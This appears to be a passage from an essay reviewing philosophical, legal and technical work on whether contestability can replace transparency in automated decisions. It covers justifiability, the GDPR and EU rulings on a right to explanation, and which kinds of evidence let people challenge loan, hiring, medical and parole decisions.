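Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about, and intrinsic value if it is good in itself. Walmsley writes in his conclusion that we need "transparency as a value", but he does not say which kind he means. His argument for contestability implicitly treats transparency as a means. One painkiller can replace another because people want painkillers for relief. Likewise, contestability can replace transparency only to the extent that people want transparency for what it achieves, and the paper names fairness, justice and impartiality. Walmsley could still hold that transparency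 has intrinsic value as well, since he calls contestability "the best we can do" where transparency fails, and the best available substitute can still leave something out.

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, argues that explanations are valuable in themselves, as well as for promoting fairness, trust and accountability, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He offers separate arguments for this from participation, knowledge and actualisation. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, similarly treat explainability as a moral duty that goes beyond anyone's right to an explanation. If either view is correct, a bank that never explains its refusals still fails its customers, even if it corrects every mistaken refusal on appeal.

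Other philosophers, several of whom Buijsman surveys, argue that respect for persons is a reason to give explanations. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests, when planning how to deal with an institution and when holding it to account afterwards. Seth Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if those subject to it can understand how it is used. On these accounts, explanations are valued as a means to people's control over their own lives, which they can lack even when the result is good.

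Contestability preserves more or less of this depending on the kind of respect in question. A hearing lets a prisoner take part in the decision, and Buijsman cites Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie's view that people should have that opportunity even when the right result does not depend on it. Walmsley comes close to this view when he compares contestability to a right of reply. An automatic error signal offers no such respect, because nobody listens to the prisoner. Neither a hearing nor an error signal provides understanding. Someone who wins an appeal without learning what went wrong cannot tell whether the same false record will count against them at another bank.

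Understanding a system also matters to the people who use it. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors who can see why an AI model recommends a treatment can compare its reasons with their own and get better at their work. A doctor who can only overrule the model can't learn from it in this way.

### Justifying the decision instead

The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued in 2026 that people who ask for transparency should ask for justifiability instead. Justifiability is a system's ability to help people understand why a decision is correct, whether or not the system reached it for those reasons. In their view, the usual reasons for wanting transparency are really reasons for wanting justifiability. They imagine an opaque model that makes recommendations and a second model that generates arguments for them, which need not describe how the first model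 works.

Their main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but its side effects would take away his enjoyment of food, which is central to his culture and to what makes his life worth living. His doctor, Susan, overlooks this and leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which happens to correlate with preferences like his. Dave might reject this good advice if he were given an accurate explanation of how the system works, because it would mention his ethnicity. A justification based on the importance of food to Dave would show Susan what she had overlooked.

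Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe the same contrast as one between motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which make the act right. They compare a justifiable system to a trial judge whose decision is appealed. The appeal judge assesses whether the stated reasons are sound, without examining the trial judge's true motives.

A plausible rationalisation can hide a bad decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu give the example of Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680 whose loan application a bank rejects. The justification is that his score is below 720, a reasonable threshold. But for similar white applicants the system uses a threshold of 660, which would also be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. Each refusal looks sensible by itself, and the banker may never notice that the thresholds differ.

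They reply that an explanation of Sam's case would not reveal the pattern either, and that regular audits can check whether the justifications are consistent with one another. They also expect false justifications to contain mistakes that a reader can catch, since people are better at finding errors in others' reasoning than in their own. The point about audits is good, but the point about mistakes does not help Sam, because nothing in his justification is false. It also assumes that readers are alert, which the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often were not. A full account of the model's rule, unlike an explanation of one refusal, could reveal the two thresholds at once. Muralidharan and Savulescu answer that a fair model may also use race as a stand-in for other facts that predict repayment, so seeing race in the formula does not settle whether the model is unfair, though it would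 give an auditor a good reason to investigate.

Muralidharan and Savulescu do not discuss Walmsley, but their argument bears on his. They agree that a challenge need not concern how the system works, since what matters is whether the decision meets the right standards. They would add that the challenger needs reasons to think it does not, and being able to object does not provide them. A justification gives the challenger something to dispute. Sam can answer "your score is below 720" by pointing to a white applicant who got the loan with a score of 680, if he can find one. Justifiability therefore works better as a support for contestability than as an alternative to it. Neither gives people the account of what actually happened to them that Colaner thinks they are owed.

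### Contestability as a kind of transparency

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* avoids choosing between transparency and contestability by defining transparency more broadly. It calls transparency "meaningful" when an institution can technically produce it, it relates to people's lived experience, and they can act on it. A freedom of information request may meet these conditions for an organised campaign group but not for a single resident who cannot interpret the documents. Contestability contributes to all three qualities because an institution can build an appeals process, people can use it to intervene when a decision seems wrong in their own lives, and it connects information with the power to change the result.

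*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* also gives conflict a more positive role than Walmsley does, since he treats the opposed interests of the state and the defendant as an obstacle to learning from feedback. The paper draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democratic politics always involves conflict and should turn enemies into legitimate adversaries. On this view, the people who run a parole system should expect prisoners to dispute its scores and give them an orderly way to do so. A hearing suits this purpose much better than an error signal, which reduces a dispute to a number.

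The broader definition is useful for designers because it discourages them from publishing information that nobody can use. But it could also let an institution claim some credit for transparency by setting up an appeals office, even if it disclosed nothing about its software. Walmsley's narrower terms make it easier to say what such an institution has provided and withheld.

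## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Walmsley writes that "transparency is not a requirement for contestability", because a person need not know "exactly how a decision was made" to challenge it. This leaves open whether the person needs a partial account of how the system works, and researchers in law, philosophy and computer science have since studied how much information a challenger needs.

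### The right to explanation in EU law

Walmsley's introduction quotes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as granting a right to an explanation of an automated decision and a right to challenge it. The quotation comes from Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help judges interpret the law but do not create rights on their own. The binding rule, Article 22, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, but it does not mention an explanation.

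Lawyers and philosophers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. On a strict reading it does not, since only a recital mentions one explicitly. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but that could mean a general description of the system rather than the reasons for one decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites scholars who derive a right to explanation from the right to contest, because they think people can't contest a decision without an explanation. If these scholars are right, the law that Walmsley quotes counts against separating contesting a decision from having it explained.

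The Court of Justice of the EU has since ruled on both articles. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the figure to lenders. When a woman asked it for information, a German court questioned whether the agency had made a "decision" at all, since the bank granted or refused loans. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the agency must then explain the score. Otherwise the agency could withhold the information because it had decided nothing, and the bank would not have the information to give.

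In the later case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the main purpose of the right to information about a decision's logic is to let people contest the decision effectively. The right to contest does not fully protect people who cannot understand the reasons before they object. The court concluded that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

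An expert advising the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value on each factor, and a year's worth of scores for checking. The Court of Justice instead required the agency to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement. It may be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

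EU law rules out part of Walmsley's proposal, because the judges held that complexity does not remove the duty to explain. They also require an account of what the agency actually did, which the kind of justification Muralidharan and Savulescu favour need not include. But the ruling supports Walmsley's narrower point, because CK does not need to know exactly how the calculation works.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that seriously affects them, and of the part a high-risk AI system played in it. The right also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the duties in Chapter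 III for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is unclear whether the amendment delays it too. The GDPR may also change. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but they still had to negotiate the final text, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### Why a challenger might need an explanation

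The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh grounds the right to explanation in "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them. The ability to contest decisions is central to it. One of Vredenburgh's examples, which Huang and Grote take up, is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs. Employers rejected him because of his personality test results. He complained that the tests excluded people with certain mental health conditions and had nothing to do with the work. Without knowing that the tests had affected the decisions, Behm could still have called the rejections unfair, as Walmsley says, but he could not have made this specific complaint.

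Some critics reply that a right to explanation would create the double standard discussed earlier. Grote himself, in earlier work with Norbert Paulo, doubted that laypeople have the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms. Others accept the right but think self-advocacy is not enough to justify it. These are serious objections to giving everybody a detailed account of a model, but they have less force against telling Behm the single fact that he was denied the interview because of the personality test.

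People who might have to run or use appeals also tend to think that explanations matter. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 responses to the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework, which made contestability a principle in its own right. Respondents considered explanation necessary because people need some information to decide whether to object. Many called opacity a major challenge for contestability, whether it came from complexity or from trade secrets. The study is evidence only of opinion, mostly that of academics and businesses, because it did not compare appeals made with and without explanations.

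To contest a decision, a person needs a working appeals procedure as well as an explanation. Lyons and colleagues cite Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation decision. Platforms often gave no instructions for appealing, and some users complained that they never got an answer.

### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask whether explaining a loan refusal to the applicant would give the bank a reason to reverse it. They first distinguish contestability from recourse. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was correct and wants to know what they could do to be approved, such as paying off another loan, while an applicant who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid the loan without changing anything.

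A refusal is normatively incorrect, in their terms, if the applicant would in fact have repaid, because the bank's own aim is to lend to people who repay. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the bank estimates a probability and sets a threshold:

lend if the probability of repayment, given the applicant's data, is above the threshold

A decision is epistemically incorrect if it differs from the one this rule would give with the applicant's true data and the true probability. Suppose the threshold is 80%. If 70% of applicants with Ana's data repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid and the refusal is therefore normatively incorrect. If 90% of applicants with Ben's data repay but the model estimates 75%, refusing him is epistemically incorrect.

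Under both definitions, the bank only has to meet its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside complaints that the threshold is too strict or that past discrimination has distorted the data. Their results therefore bear much more on Walmsley's claim about challenging decisions as erroneous than on his claim about challenging them as unjust.

Three methods from explainable AI can be used without looking inside the model. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in a loan applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) varies the data slightly many times and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, which shows whether each factor raises or lowers the model's estimate for people like the applicant. Anchors looks for a condition that almost guarantees the same decision for similar people, such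 as a long loan combined with a low account balance.

People usually hope that such an explanation will conflict with common sense and so expose a mistake. In one test on German credit data, a model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also showed that a larger request raised the estimate. Asking for more money should not make anyone more creditworthy, so something is wrong with the model. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal should stand.

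A small model adapted from the paper's proofs shows that the problem affects all three methods. The bank lends if the chance of repayment is above 0.5, and its model estimates that chance as follows:

estimate = 2 × true chance, if the true chance is below 0.5

estimate = 2 − 2 × true chance, otherwise

The model therefore lends to people whose true chance is between 0.25 and 0.75, when it should lend to everyone above 0.5.

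- **Counterfactual explanation:** An applicant with a true chance of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and no loan. A very similar person at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The two should get the same decision, but the right decision for both is a refusal.
- **LIME:** Around an applicant at 0.60, the estimate falls as the true chance rises, which is absurd. Yet the model lends to this applicant, as it should, and makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of them.
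- **Anchors:** For an applicant at 0.55, the method finds that the model lends to anyone between 0.25 and 0.75. That breaks the sound rule that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan, but this applicant is above 0.5 and the loan is correct.

In each case, the explanation reveals a real fault in how the model treats people similar to the applicant, but the decision about the applicant is right. Common sense can also be wrong to expect that similar applicants should get the same decision. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, who is too young to take on the debt. Since most models make errors in cases similar to most people's, finding one is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision.

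### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals.

Suppose a bank trains 20 equally good models, and 13 would refuse an applicant while 7 would grant the loan. If granting is epistemically correct, 13 of the 20 are wrong. If refusing is correct, 7 are wrong. The estimated chance that a randomly drawn model errs on this applicant is therefore at least

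min(13/20, 7/20) = 0.35

This holds if the 20 models and the bank's model are independent random draws from the same selection process, the bank has no good reason to prefer its model to the others, and the applicant's data are correct. With only 20 models, the figure is a rough estimate, and on average this method puts the bound slightly too low.

The 35% bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what that model decided, so it is not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If 19 models would grant the loan and only the bank's would refuse it, the bound falls to 5%, even though the applicant's case is much stronger. Applicants should therefore ask how many models favoured each decision, as well as for the bound. A split of 13 to 7 in favour of refusal shows that the outcome depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a human to review the case but hardly a reason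 to grant the loan automatically.

Wrong data give people a simpler ground for contesting a decision. For example, a bank may have attached a court judgment to the wrong person because two people share a name. If the applicant can prove the mistake, and the model approves the loan with the corrected record, the bank should reverse its refusal. This argument assumes that the model is reliable, but the bank can hardly deny that while continuing to use it. To make such a challenge, people need to see the data held about them and find out what the model would decide with different data.

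The remaining kind is evidence that the system never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, the student can produce drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given the submitted text but unreasonable given all the evidence. Such evidence is usually the closest a challenger can get to showing that a decision is normatively incorrect, though no evidence could reveal some mistakes, such as refusing a loan to a borrower who would have repaid it only by winning the lottery.

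In support, the paper offers a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This holds for a threshold of 50%, but not for every other threshold. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each have an 85% chance. The bank lends to all of them and 30 default, so it makes 30 mistakes. New evidence then shows that half have a 95% chance and half a 75% chance. The bank now lends only to the first half, 5 of whom default, and refuses the second half, 75 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 80 mistakes. The bank may still be better off, because a default usually costs it much more than a missed customer. Even so, the student's drafts remain a good reason to drop the accusation.

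Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to all this evidence. The claim is strongest for personal data, since the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that people can check whether the data held about them are correct. The right to express a view is also consistent with letting people submit new evidence. Reading the GDPR to include a right to learn how 20 models disagree is much bolder, and neither ruling addresses it. Such a right would also require companies to train models they do not intend to use.

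### Letting people question the system

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for useful information. It must be strong enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily to overturn the decision. By that standard, an error in a case similar to the applicant's can be worth knowing about. They worry that a single counterfactual explanation, chosen by the institution, will often fail to reveal the error that matters.

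Discrimination is the kind of error that counterfactual explanations can reveal best. An applicant who is told "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" has enough grounds to demand a review. But many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and an employer may choose to tell the applicant instead that a PhD would have helped. Bias can also depend on a combination of characteristics. Being white or being a man might make no difference alone, even though being a white man would have secured the interview. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

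Other errors are harder to find with a counterfactual explanation. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" would help him find the mistake only if he knows how thalassaemia affects iron levels. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would help her only if it happened to mention that ratio, whereas she would see the error at once if the bank showed her the record.

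Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of questions themselves. Behm could ask what would have happened if he had done better on the personality test, and then if he had been of a different race. Since he might not know which questions to ask, they also recommend case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, an idea they take from Vredenburgh.

The limit on questions protects privacy and trade secrets. Someone who knew the general form of the invented reoffending formula discussed earlier, which adds points for arrests, a jailed parent and house moves, could reconstruct it with only four queries. More questions also make gaming easier, and case workers cost money. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this cost is tolerable. They also assume that the decision is fully automated, so their proposal would need further work before it could apply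 to a parole board that combines a score with its own judgement.

These cases support Walmsley's claim as it applies to a system's inner workings. Aisha can win without learning how the bank's software works, and so can the student with the drafts. A complete account of the model would not be enough for Yaojun, whose challenge depends on a medical fact that the model does not contain. But Aisha needs to see her record, and Behm needs to know that the test result changed the outcome. What Behm needs is a small piece of token functional transparency, and an employer can obtain it even from a system that nobody understands, by running the system again with a different test result. The system's complexity therefore does not excuse an institution that offers appeals but refuses to show people their data or rerun the calculation.
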